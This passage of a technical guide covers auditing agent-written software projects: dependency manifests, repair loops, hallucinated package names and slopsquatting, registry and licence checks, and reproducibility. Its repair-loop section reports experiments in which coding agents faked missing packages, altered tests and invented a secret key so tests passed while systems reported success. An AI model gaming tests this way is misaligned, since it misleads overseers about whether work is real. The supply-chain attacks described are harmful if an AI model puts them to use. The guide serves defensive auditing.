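The sets can differ in three ways. A *phantom* package is declared but never loaded, and a *hidden* package is loaded but not declared. Vangala and Malik call packages that are installed but never loaded *bloat*. In the formulas below, `|D|` is the number of packages in D, `D \ L` means the packages in D that are not in L, and `D ∩ L` means the packages in both.

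```
phantom rate          = |D \ L| / |D|
hidden rate           = |L \ D| / |L|
unused installed rate = |I \ L| / |I|

precision = |D ∩ L| / |D|
recall    = |D ∩ L| / |L|
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision is the share of declared packages that the program loads, and recall is the share of loaded packages that the manifest declares. F1 combines them into one score, which is high only if both are high.

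Suppose the asthma project's manifest lists three packages: `pandas`, `openpyxl` (which lets `pandas` read Excel files) and `requests` (which downloads web pages). The agent planned to download the hospital data, then switched to a local Excel file and left `requests` in the manifest. A trace might give this result.

| Packages | Declared | Installed | Loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, openpyxl | yes | yes | yes |
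| numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata, six, et-xmlfile | no | yes | yes |
| requests | yes | yes | no |
| urllib3, idna, certifi, charset-normalizer | no | yes | no |

The manifest declares 3 packages, pip installs 13, and the program loads 8. The program loads 2 of the 3 declared packages, so precision is 67% and the phantom rate (declared but not loaded) is 33%. The manifest declares only 2 of the 8 loaded packages, so recall is 25% and the hidden rate (loaded but not declared) is 75%. F1 is 0.36. The program doesn't load 5 of the 13 installed packages, so the unused installed rate is 38%.

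The project installs and runs without trouble despite these poor scores. The agent only needs to delete `requests` and the four packages it brings in. The six hidden packages do no harm because pip installs them every time.

### What manifest accuracy does and doesn't measure

The table shows Vangala and Malik's averages for the three agents together. The last column is the average growth ratio, meaning installed packages divided by declared ones.

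| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.944 | 0.713 | 0.765 | 2.06 |
| Java | 0.940 | 0.653 | 0.708 | 3.97 |
| JavaScript | 0.413 | 0.258 | 0.219 | 11.40 |
| C++ | 0.049 | 0.729 | 0.018 | about 1 |

Vangala and Malik conclude that nobody should trust an agent's manifest in JavaScript or C++ without checking it at runtime. They consider hidden packages the worse problem, calling them "runtime-active code that no scan ever examines", but that is true only of a scanner that reads just the manifest. Many projects also have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, including transitive ones. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) excluded lockfiles from its count of the packages that agents add, because they list so many that the project doesn't use directly. A security scanner that reads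 the lockfile or the container's package list will find the hidden packages.

The most common hidden packages in Python were `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, which pip installs along with `pandas`. In Java they were two parts of the Jackson data library that typically come with its main package. Low recall in these languages therefore mostly reflects packages that the package manager installed automatically. The agents still failed to follow instructions, since the prompt also asked for transitive dependencies. But a package manager can list those from an actual installation, so there is little reason to make a model recall them.

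Some hidden packages can break a project. Vangala and colleagues describe a machine-learning project whose manifest named scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, while its code also imported numpy directly. The project can run because the other packages need numpy and install it, but it would break if they stopped doing so. Matplotlib in the asthma project is a worse case, because no other package installs it and the program crashes. The hidden rate counts all these cases alike. An auditor should instead list the packages that the project's own code imports and check that the manifest names each one.

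A low F1 score for a manifest does not predict that the project will fail. Gemini's JavaScript manifests had an F1 of 0.005, yet 84% of those projects ran on the first attempt and all of them ran eventually. Claude's Java manifests scored 0.758, but only 18% of those projects ran on the first attempt.

One reason is that the scores ignore version numbers, which can decide whether a program runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DI-BENCH*, a benchmark in which models fill in the missing manifests of existing projects. In one example, the code used a feature that scikit-learn has since removed. The model named the right package but specified version 1.2.2 or later, so the program crashed. On Python projects, GPT-4o had a precision of 62% and a recall of 74%, but only 43% of the projects passed their own tests. DeepSeek V3, the best model in the study, reached 48%. Keeping GPT-4o's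 choice of packages but correcting details such as versions raised its pass rate to 55% in Python, and from 11% to 39% in Rust. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but a wrong version would still break a program today.

The C++ scores reflect the method more than the agents' performance. Many C++ libraries are *header-only*, meaning the compiler copies their code into the program. The finished program never opens a separate library file, so the tracer cannot detect the library. The agents declared one such library, nlohmann_json, in 65 successful projects, and all 65 declarations counted as phantoms. Differences in naming also distort the scores. In the lists of common mismatches, openssl appears 16 times as a phantom and crypto 16 times as a hidden package. OpenSSL's encryption code is in a file called libcrypto, so the comparison has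 probably counted some correct declarations as two errors each.

A trace also covers only the parts of the program that ran. If the asthma project loads matplotlib only when a user asks for a chart, a trace of a run that produces only the table will make matplotlib look like a phantom, and an auditor who deletes it will break the charts. Vangala and Malik assume such cases are rare but did not measure their frequency. It is safer to run every documented command under the tracer before removing a package, and then to repeat the commands in a clean container without it.

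Java projects often bundle all their libraries into a single archive, and the tracer then records the program opening only that file. Vangala and Malik therefore had to unpack the archives and run the programs from the separate files.

The declared set comes from the agent's first manifest, but the loaded set comes from the final program. A package that the agent dropped during repair therefore counts as a phantom, even if the final manifest no longer lists it. This could affect many of Claude's Java projects, since 82% of them needed repair. An auditor deciding whether to release a project should compare the final manifest with the final program.

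### Different packages every time

The 400 repeated runs show how much an agent's choices vary. Vangala and Malik compared the package names in Claude's manifests from three separate runs of each task. None of the 183 combinations of task and language that they could compare had the same set of package names in all three runs.

They measured the overlap between two manifests by dividing the number of packages in both by the number in at least one. If one run declares pandas and openpyxl and another declares pandas, tabulate and click, they share one package out of four, so the overlap is 0.25. Claude's average ranged from 0.07 in JavaScript to 0.14 in Java. For a typical Python task, the three manifests together listed between five and six packages, and usually no package appeared in all three. In just over half of the comparisons between two different agents, the manifests had no package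 in common.

Two good programs can do the same job with different packages, so this variation isn't a defect in itself. But a reviewer who approves one version learns little about the next. If the analyst asks the agent to write the asthma project again, even with the same prompt, someone has to review the new version's packages. The analyst can avoid a second review by releasing the version that passed the audit, along with its lockfile.

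Some of the variation is avoidable, because many of the packages were unnecessary. Before the experiment, Vangala and Malik marked the tasks that each language's standard library could handle alone. Claude still declared at least one external package in 91.8% of these tasks, averaged over the four languages. Its rate was 100% in C++ and at least 84% in each of the others. Gemini's rate was similar in JavaScript. Codex added far fewer packages in Python and JavaScript, but still added them in more than half of the C++ tasks.

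Every extra package is more code to check and update, so an auditor has good reason to ask what each one is for. But the rates may exaggerate how often agents add unnecessary packages. The prompt asked for a manifest with all dependencies and a README explaining them, which could encourage an agent to include some. The researchers also judged for themselves which tasks needed no packages, and a package can be worth having even when the standard library would do. For instance, Pandas can replace a page of code for reading and summarising a table.

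### When a repair loop hides the problem

A repair loop runs the project, gives any error to an agent to fix, and repeats until the project passes. Vangala and Malik did this by hand, and several systems now do it automatically. The loop works well when the error has a legitimate fix, such as adding matplotlib to the manifest, but it can damage the environment. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older system, Repo2Run, tried to set up a home-automation project. When the official installation command failed, the agent repeated similar commands and then switched to pip, which installed different versions and caused a string of new errors.

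SetupX saves a snapshot of the container before it tries a fix, so the agent can undo a series of bad repairs. A second agent then looks for faults in the result, and a third checks whether each reported fault is real. On 100 Python projects, SetupX had a pass rate of 92% and Claude Code 73%, with both using the same model. However, SetupX's own two checking agents decided which projects passed, and Matter's experiments show that those agents can be fooled.

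Matter examined what a repair loop does when no legitimate fix exists. It describes four small projects, each of which needs a package that the agent has no honest way to obtain. For example, one package is on a private server that requires a password, and another is available only from its vendor. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake version of the package or alters the tests, so the correct response is to stop and report the problem.

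In the first trials, with Repo2Run and SetupX running on several models, almost every agent wrote a fake package, and both systems reported success. Matter then told the agents in SetupX not to write substitutes for missing packages and to report that setup was impossible. The agents faked the package in all 16 runs without this rule and in 15 of 24 runs with it. When Matter put the rule in the project's contributor guide instead, they faked the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because many agents never opened the guide.

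In another trial, Matter added a security test to a real project. The test needed a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that supplied it, and changed the test to expect a signature made with that key.

A rule worked much better when the agent also had a clear way to stop and report the problem. Matter built a simple setup agent with a direct rule and this option, and neither model tested, Qwen3.5-Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in any of 16 runs. Getting the same result in Repo2Run also required a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

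The four projects were designed to be impossible, so these rates don't measure how often agents fake packages in ordinary work. Still, they are reason to check any project that passes after automatic repair. An auditor can compare the repaired files with the originals, looking for changed tests and for new files named after a package. The auditor can also use the trace to see where each package was loaded from. A genuine Python package normally loads from the folder where pip installs packages, whereas a fake one may load from the project's own folder. A final run in a fresh container will not by itself expose the fake, because the fake is now part of the project.

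### Why the two studies disagree

Vangala took part in both studies, which tested agents from the same three companies on clean Ubuntu systems, but some of their results differ sharply. In the 2025 study, 80% of Claude's Java projects ran on the first attempt, compared with 18% in the 2026 study. The rate for Gemini's Python projects fell from 100% to 32%. Other rates barely changed, such as Codex's for Python, or improved, such as Claude's for JavaScript, which rose from 60% to 96%.

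The samples are small, but chance can't explain the largest gaps. Claude succeeded on 20 of 25 Java projects in the first study (95% confidence interval about 61% to 91%) and 9 of 50 in the second (about 10% to 31%).

The tasks were different. The earlier prompts included web servers and programs that use databases, and 14 of the 95 failures were projects that started but needed an outside service to work fully. Vangala and Malik excluded any task that relied on such a service. That exclusion should have made their tasks easier to run, so it cannot account for the falls.

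The prompts may matter more. The first study asked for all dependencies and their versions, while the second also asked explicitly for transitive dependencies, each pinned to an exact version. An agent that writes such a list from memory has to choose many versions that exist and work together, and a single bad choice can stop the installation. Vangala and Malik found that projects with longer manifests failed more often at the first attempt in Python, Java and C++. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder tasks may also need more packages.

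Vangala and Malik regard their detailed prompt as the agents' best case and expect shorter prompts to produce worse manifests. But if pinning dependency versions from memory causes failures, a shorter prompt could produce projects that run more often. They designed a shorter prompt but left the comparison for later work.

The environments also differed. The test machine in the first study had 91 packages installed before any project was added. Of these, 20 were not part of the standard Ubuntu system, and one of those could have supplied a dependency that a manifest left out. The containers in the second study held little beyond each language's basic tools and the tracer. The agents had changed too, but it is hard to tell by how much because Vangala and Malik do not name the model versions they used.

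An organisation therefore shouldn't choose an agent for Java or Python based on either study. It would learn more by running 20 or 30 of its own typical tasks in its own image.

### Whether newer agents do better

Vangala and Malik state in their abstract that newer agents show no meaningful improvement, but their paper doesn't compare older and newer versions. Comparing the two studies doesn't support the claim either, for the reasons above.

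Newer models are clearly better at building whole projects that work in a fresh container. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models written specifications for 186 projects in 11 languages. Each model started with an empty folder and had to write the project and a script to install it. The researchers copied the result into a new container and ran the script, and the project then had to pass every hidden test. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 22.6% of the projects, Opus 4.8 on 51.9% and Opus 5 on 67.7%. Opus 4.6 ran at a lower effort setting than the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Google's models all ran at the same setting, and the success rate rose from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 36.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

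Later models do well on a smaller benchmark. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 18 combinations of models and agent programs build 17 projects, and again a project had to pass every hidden test in a fresh container. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 projects in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in OpenCode. The projects they didn't complete still passed at least 94% of the tests. The agent program made a difference, as GPT-6 Astra completed only 12 projects in OpenCode and Opus 5.5 only 11 in Claude Code, but some of that difference may be chance because there was only one run per project. The first 11 projects were also copies of well-known software that was probably in the models' training data.

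These are harder tests than executable reliability, because the programs have to give correct results as well as run. But neither benchmark checks the manifest. Both supply containers with the required packages already installed and switch off the network, so a project with an empty manifest could still pass. In *Zero2Repo* the judging container doesn't run an installation step. According to *EnvAgent* (2026), most coding agents likewise rely on an environment that already works, both during development and when researchers evaluate them.

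The newer models probably write fewer of the code bugs that caused half of the failures in 2025, but we don't yet know whether they also write better manifests. A test would have to give old and new models the same prompts, start each project in a bare container with access to the package registry, and install only what the manifest names.

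## Checking that packages exist and can be trusted

A clean-environment run shows whether the packages in a manifest install, but not whether they can be trusted. The main registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, let anyone with an email address publish a package and don't review first uploads. Some packages also run code during installation, before the program imports them. An auditor should therefore test the installation in a container without passwords or private data, and check the packages before installing them on any other machine.

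### How a model invents a package name

In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research agent for a small web application. The code crashed, and the agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy`, a package that did not exist. The name is plausible because Starlette is a real Python web framework and a reverse proxy is a common type of server.

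A language model builds a package name from fragments that tend to occur together, without checking the result against a registry. Park found that models often combine familiar fragments this way when a task calls for new or obscure packages. Models also use package names from other languages, such as the JavaScript package `serverless` in a Python project.

In what security researchers call *slopsquatting*, an attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, notes which recommended packages don't exist, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. Anyone who later gets the same recommendation and follows it will install the attacker's code.

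The attack depends on models repeating the same invented package names, which they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

In an early demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that several models had recommended. Willison (2024) reported that it drew 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may not have come from a model's advice, because `huggingface-cli` is also a real command that people might have tried to install.

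### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 21.7% of the packages that open models recommended did not exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models, which were all versions of OpenAI's GPT. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

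These percentages are shares of recommended packages, so they do not mean that 5.2% of programs contained an invented name. Only about 7% of the output included an install command. The researchers got the other names by asking each model, twice per sample, which packages the task or the code needed. The models could not search the web or try to install anything.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. These models also could not search or install packages.

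| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other, mainly because it produced no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model. More than half of these names differ from an existing package's name by one character.

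Higher figures are still in circulation. The first version of the study, from May 2026, gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names, and Churilov repeated them in a conference talk in October. In November, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and withdrew the old numbers. Claude Haiku's count of invented names fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest correction, 189 mentions, came from code that was correct. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code (scikit-image is imported as `skimage`), and the first version had counted some of the names used in code as inventions.

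The best of the five models roughly matches GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate in the earlier study, 3.59%. The open model, DeepSeek, is now close to the commercial ones. The comparison with the earlier study is rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the answers instead of asking the models for lists.

Agents that can search for and install packages should invent fewer package names. If nobody has registered an invented name, the installation fails and the agent sees the error. Park tested this in 2025 on the ten tasks, out of 100, that had produced the most invented names. Coding agents invented about half as many names as models working alone. The code editor Cursor, connected to live search and documentation, invented even fewer, but still a few. Because the ten tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the results don't show how often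 agents invent names in everyday work. Agents also seldom add packages to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests.

An agent that installs packages will therefore correct many of the harmless made-up package names by itself, but it gets no error when an attacker has already registered the name.

### Looking the name up in the registry

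The simplest check is to look up each package name in the registry. *YUL* presents a tool of the same name that does this whenever an agent tries to save a manifest. If a package is missing from the registry, YUL blocks the save and tells the agent to choose a real one. In one trial, Claude Code followed a prompt to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, and YUL blocked the edit.

Looking up every import on PyPI raises false alarms, because Python's standard library comes with the language and many of its modules have no PyPI entry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate of invented Python names was 24.7% when the researchers accounted for the standard library and 32.3% when they did not.

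The false passes matter more. They occur when somebody has registered an invented name, so the lookup succeeds. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 acquired a package within about six months. One had carried malware, one was empty and one was a declared name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so we don't know how many were attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

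A name can also belong to a real package that is the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 179 recommendations that a classifier had flagged as suspect, all made by locally run coding models. About half of the names existed on PyPI, but many of those looked like imitations or leftovers. The models had written `pil` for Pillow, `skimage` for scikit-image and `faiss` for faiss-cpu. A reviewer needs to confirm that the package is the one the code was written for, usually by following a link from the project's website.

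Even official instructions can name packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following an instruction in the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, to run `npx mikro-orm-esm`. The `npx` command downloads an npm package and runs it in one step, but no package named `mikro-orm-esm` existed.

### An invented name in 237 repositories

Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, then searched GitHub for other `npx` commands that named missing packages. One name, `react-codeshift`, kept appearing. It combines the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

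In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced the invented package name `react-codeshift` to a single commit on 17 October 2025 that added 47 model-written agent skills to a public repository. At least two of the skills contained an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the command. About 100 were forks (GitHub's linked copies of a repository) that kept the file in its original place, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects. Someone had translated the file into Japanese, and someone else had replaced `npx` with an equivalent command but kept the invented name.

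On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the name `react-codeshift` with an empty package so that no attacker could, and nobody was harmed. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Such downloads usually stop after a day, but this package kept getting one to four a day over the five days that Eriksen reported. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill, which is likely, though download counts can't distinguish an agent from a person who typed the command.

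A lookup would have flagged the name on 13 January but not on 15 January. A check that read only manifests would have missed it on both days, because the command was in the skill's written instructions. An auditor has to search SKILL.md files, scripts and documentation for every command that downloads a package, including `npx`, `bunx`, `pnpm dlx`, `yarn dlx` and `pip install`.

Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026) audited one of the two skills on 7 March, and by then the skill called the real jscodeshift instead. Some of the copies probably still contain the old command, since most copied skills never receive later edits made to the original.

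### Restricting the model to real names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from inventing package names by restricting which tokens, or pieces of text, it can generate. From the moment the model writes `pip install` until the end of the command, PackMonitor allows only tokens that could still lead to a name on a list of real packages.

Suppose the list contains only `pandas`, `pandera` and `pillow`, and the model has written `pip install pand`. PackMonitor allows `as` and `era`, but blocks `ora` because no listed name starts with `pandora`. It also blocks a space, since `pand` is not a complete name. It blocks a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

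```
if token v is allowed:   p(v) = exp(score(v)) / Σ exp(score(u)),  summed over allowed tokens u
otherwise:               p(v) = 0
```

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five small open models from 2023 and 2024, using a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI. It reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. Retraining a model on clean examples had worked less well in earlier research. It cut one model's rate of nonexistent packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but also lowered the model's score on a standard coding test from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor did not change scores on that test, as expected, since it acts only on install commands.

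PackMonitor guarantees only that a package exists, so a name registered by an attacker will still be on the list. A model that was about to invent a name must now finish with a real one, which may have nothing to do with the task, and the experiments did not measure how often that happens. The tested version also ignores manifests, where agents often declare packages. Because PackMonitor needs the model's token scores, whoever runs the model has to install it, and an auditor can't apply it to finished code.

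### Package age and maintainer history

A package registered under a name that an AI model invented tends to look different from an established package. It may be a few weeks old, with one release and a publisher who has no other packages. An auditor can read these details from the registry and hold any very new or obscure package until a person has reviewed it. This check would have flagged `react-codeshift` after Eriksen registered it. It will also flag some legitimate new packages, so it works better as a reason for review than as an automatic block.

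A good history does not show that a package is safe if an attacker has since taken it over. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, an npm package with 671,000 downloads a month. The attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated release process, without stealing a password, so the versions appeared under the genuine name. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package* (2025) records malware in a package from Zapier, an established software company, after someone took over an npm account.

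Checking the version's age as well as the package's would help here. Some teams wait several days before accepting any new release, which gives others time to discover an attack but also delays security fixes.

### Known vulnerabilities

Public databases list the versions of each package that have known security faults. An auditor can look up every package in the lockfile.

Agents choose vulnerable package versions somewhat more often than people do. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied pull requests in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. In 37% of them, compared with 13% for people, the fix required a new major version,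 which can break existing code.

Agents' pull requests also fixed fewer vulnerable dependencies than people's did (826 compared with 1,975) and introduced more (924 compared with 659). Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and people may have done more of the updates made solely for security.

Agents make these choices partly because models learned old version numbers in training. The YUL experiments ran agents on 60 tasks, three times each, and measured how often a declaration excluded the latest release.

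| Where the agent declared the package | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm and PyPI | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

The agents did well in Python and JavaScript because they used commands that fetch the newest version automatically. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose one deliberately, such as an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7.

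When YUL blocked outdated versions, Opus switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 cases and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's messages as an attack because they named versions newer than its training data. In one run, its output stated that version 7 of a package did not exist.

Models invent version numbers as well. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* (2026) found that even the best models without live data made up about 1 in 16 of the upgrades they recommended. Sonatype sells a product that supplies such data. An invented version does less damage than an invented name because the installation fails.

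A vulnerability lookup misses any fault that nobody has reported yet. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes malware that spread through 170 npm packages and into PyPI, where it reached version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the AI company Mistral's package. The attack had no CVE, the identifier that many vulnerability databases use. YUL's rule of always requiring the latest release would not have helped, because it accepts a malicious release for as long as that release is the latest. Teams using such a rule should add a waiting period, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

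### Licences

A licence sets the terms on which others may use a package. Some licences allow almost anything, but the GNU General Public License (GPL) generally requires anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to release that program under the GPL too. If the asthma project depended on a GPL package, another health authority could still run the project, but a company could not include it in a closed commercial product.

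The usual licence check compares the licence label of every installed package with a list of licences that the organisation accepts. It has to cover transitive dependencies, because their terms also apply. *YUL* leaves licence checking to future work.

A package's licence label can be wrong, because the publisher fills it in. If a package is labelled with the permissive MIT licence but contains a file copied from a GPL project, a check that reads only the label will pass it. The check will also miss GPL code that the model has reproduced from its training data directly in the project's source, because that code has no package label. Finding either problem requires a tool that compares the code itself with known projects, and a disputed match may need a lawyer.

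### Pinned versions and checksums

A manifest that lists `pandas>=2` can install different code next month. Pinning the version, as in `pandas==2.2.3`, is meant to prevent that. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that agents specified a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added.

A version number does not guarantee that a package file is unchanged, so a lockfile usually also records a *checksum*, a short code computed from the file's contents. When someone installs the project, the package manager recomputes the checksum and stops if it differs from the recorded one. This protects users if anyone alters or replaces the file after the audit.

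The label alone is not enough for GitHub Actions. Agents typically wrote `actions/checkout@v4`, but the owner can point the `v4` tag at different code at any time. YUL had the agents replace the tag with a commit identifier, which always refers to the same code.

A checksum only proves that the file hasn't changed. If the analyst had created the lockfile while the infected `mistralai` 2.4.6 was on PyPI, the checksum would have matched on every machine, and each would have installed the malware. The lockfile should therefore record packages that have passed the other checks. Because a pinned version never updates itself, someone also has to repeat the vulnerability lookup after release.

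### An approved internal registry

Organisations with enough resources may run their own registry, containing only reviewed packages, and set their package managers to use only that registry. An invented package name then fails to install, even if an attacker has registered it publicly.

The restriction to the internal registry has to be set in the network or the package manager's settings, where a coding agent can't override it, because a written instruction is not enough. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects with tampered setup instructions. The agents were fairly good at noticing suspicious package names, but installed from untrusted registries "almost unconditionally".

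Even with an internal registry, a package manager can install the wrong package if it also searches a public registry. An attacker who learns the name of an organisation's private package can publish another under the same name, and the package manager may choose the public package, for instance because it has a higher version number. Churilov traces this attack, called *dependency confusion*, to a 2021 disclosure by Alex Birsan. Checking names alone does not catch the attack, because the name is on the approved list. Blocking public registries prevents it, but reviewers then have to approve every new package and security update before anyone can use it.

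## Reproducing outputs and withholding those that depend on a failed step

A project can install cleanly from trusted packages and still produce a different table on its second run. An auditor who finds a difference has to decide whether it matters, trace its cause, and identify which outputs it affects.

### Why a second run can differ

Many analyses use random numbers, for instance to fill in missing values. A program generates them from a starting value called the *seed*, so fixing the seed normally makes a run repeatable. An auditor can test this by running the program twice with the same seed. If the results differ, some part of the program may be drawing random numbers without using the seed. Running the program with a few other seeds shows how much the output depends on chance. Xu and Yang warn in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) that a seed may not give the same numbers on another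 platform, and that parallel processing makes seeds harder to control.

Parallel arithmetic usually causes much smaller differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. When several processors share a long sum, the order can change from run to run. If the difference disappears when the program uses only one processor, parallel arithmetic is the likely cause. The auditor can then either keep the program on one processor or allow for rounding.

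A new library version can change a default setting or an algorithm. The auditor can detect this by running the project once with the versions in the lockfile and once with the newest ones. Installing from the lockfile prevents such changes.

The data can also change while the code stays the same, for example if the health authority corrects its 2025 hospital file. A checksum of each input file, saved at the first run, shows whether the second run used the same data. Live services are harder to control because their responses can change at any time. Running the project without a network connection reveals these services, because calls to them fail. The auditor can then save a dated copy of each response and release it with the project, if the service's terms allow that.

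Metacheck, a tool that reruns the code shared with research papers, can cut off the network in this way. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) explains that the tool first installs any missing packages with the network on, without running the paper's own code. It then runs each script offline in a container, with a default time limit of ten minutes. The container image for R code already holds about 750 packages, so a successful run there doesn't test the manifest.

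A language model inside the workflow may answer the same question differently each time. Developers can reduce this variation by fixing the seed and setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, tried this by sending each of 16 prompts six times to a model server on their own hardware. The decisions stayed the same, but the wording varied because the server's cache depended on the order of earlier calls.

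### Comparing two runs

1. Record checksums of the inputs, the version of the code, the lockfile, the seeds and the settings.
2. Decide which outputs must match exactly and how far each of the others may differ. Write the limits down before the rerun.
3. Run the project from the beginning in a fresh container, and save the result of every intermediate step.
4. Compare the outputs value by value, including any numbers in the text.
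5. If a value falls outside its limit, compare the intermediate results in order. The difference begins at the first step whose inputs match but whose result doesn't.

Names, counts and rankings should normally match exactly when code is rerun, while decimal numbers need a tolerance. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain and Koop, 2025) compares reruns of notebooks, which are documents that combine code, text and results, and treats two decimal numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.000000001. This tolerance allows for rounding differences but is too strict for results that change with the random seed.

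Hossain and Koop also assign a similarity score between 0 and 1 to each output that doesn't match. The scores help an auditor find differences, but the verdict shouldn't depend on them. The method compares printed results as text, so with the formula's usual settings, "p = 0.04" and "p = 0.06" score 0.95 even though they lie on opposite sides of 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

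The choice of tolerance can decide whether a project passes. Suppose the asthma project fills gaps in the hospital data with random draws, and the agent did not fix the random seed. Two runs might give these results.

| Output | First run | Second run | Difference | Exact match | Within 1% | Within 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions per 10,000 people, East | 31.24 | 31.15 | 0.3% | no | yes | yes |
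| Admissions per 10,000 people, West | 31.18 | 31.21 | 0.1% | no | yes | yes |
| Estimated effect of pollution | 2.10 | 1.81 | 13.8% | no | no | yes |

The 15% limit comes from Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They call a result *precisely* reproduced if every statistic matches, and *approximately* reproduced if every statistic is within 15% of the original and any p-value is within 0.05. If the pollution estimate has a standard error of 1.00 in both runs, its p-value rises from 0.036 to 0.070. The result therefore counts as approximately reproduced, although it is statistically significant only in the first run.

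Even the 1% limit misses a change in the Top-5 table. If East and West rank fifth and sixth in the first run, they swap places in the second, so the table lists a different district. The auditor should compare the rankings as well as the rates. Fixing the seed would make the table repeatable, but the choice between East and West would still be arbitrary, so the table should report them as too close to separate.

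An auditor who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can turn many failures into passes. In SCORE, the research programme behind Miske and colleagues' study, independent analysts also chose their own methods for reanalysing the data of 100 papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow limit, and 57% within a limit four times as wide.

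Agents can help compare outputs and trace discrepancies. In a system built by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), agents rewrite a study's analysis from a description of its methods, without seeing the original code or results. A fixed procedure then compares the new tables with the published ones cell by cell, and another step traces each discrepancy to its cause.

An output may fail to reproduce for reasons outside the code. The 20% Statistician demonstrates Metacheck on a small psychology paper with deliberate mistakes. Some numbers in the paper's text don't come from the shared code, and the shared data include a value that the authors removed before their analysis.

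### Workflows that call a model

Suppose the asthma project used a language model to read discharge notes and decide which admissions were for asthma. The model might count 110 admissions in North on one run and 108 on the next. There is no single correct output to compare with, so the auditor needs to run the model on the same notes many times and look at the distribution of counts.

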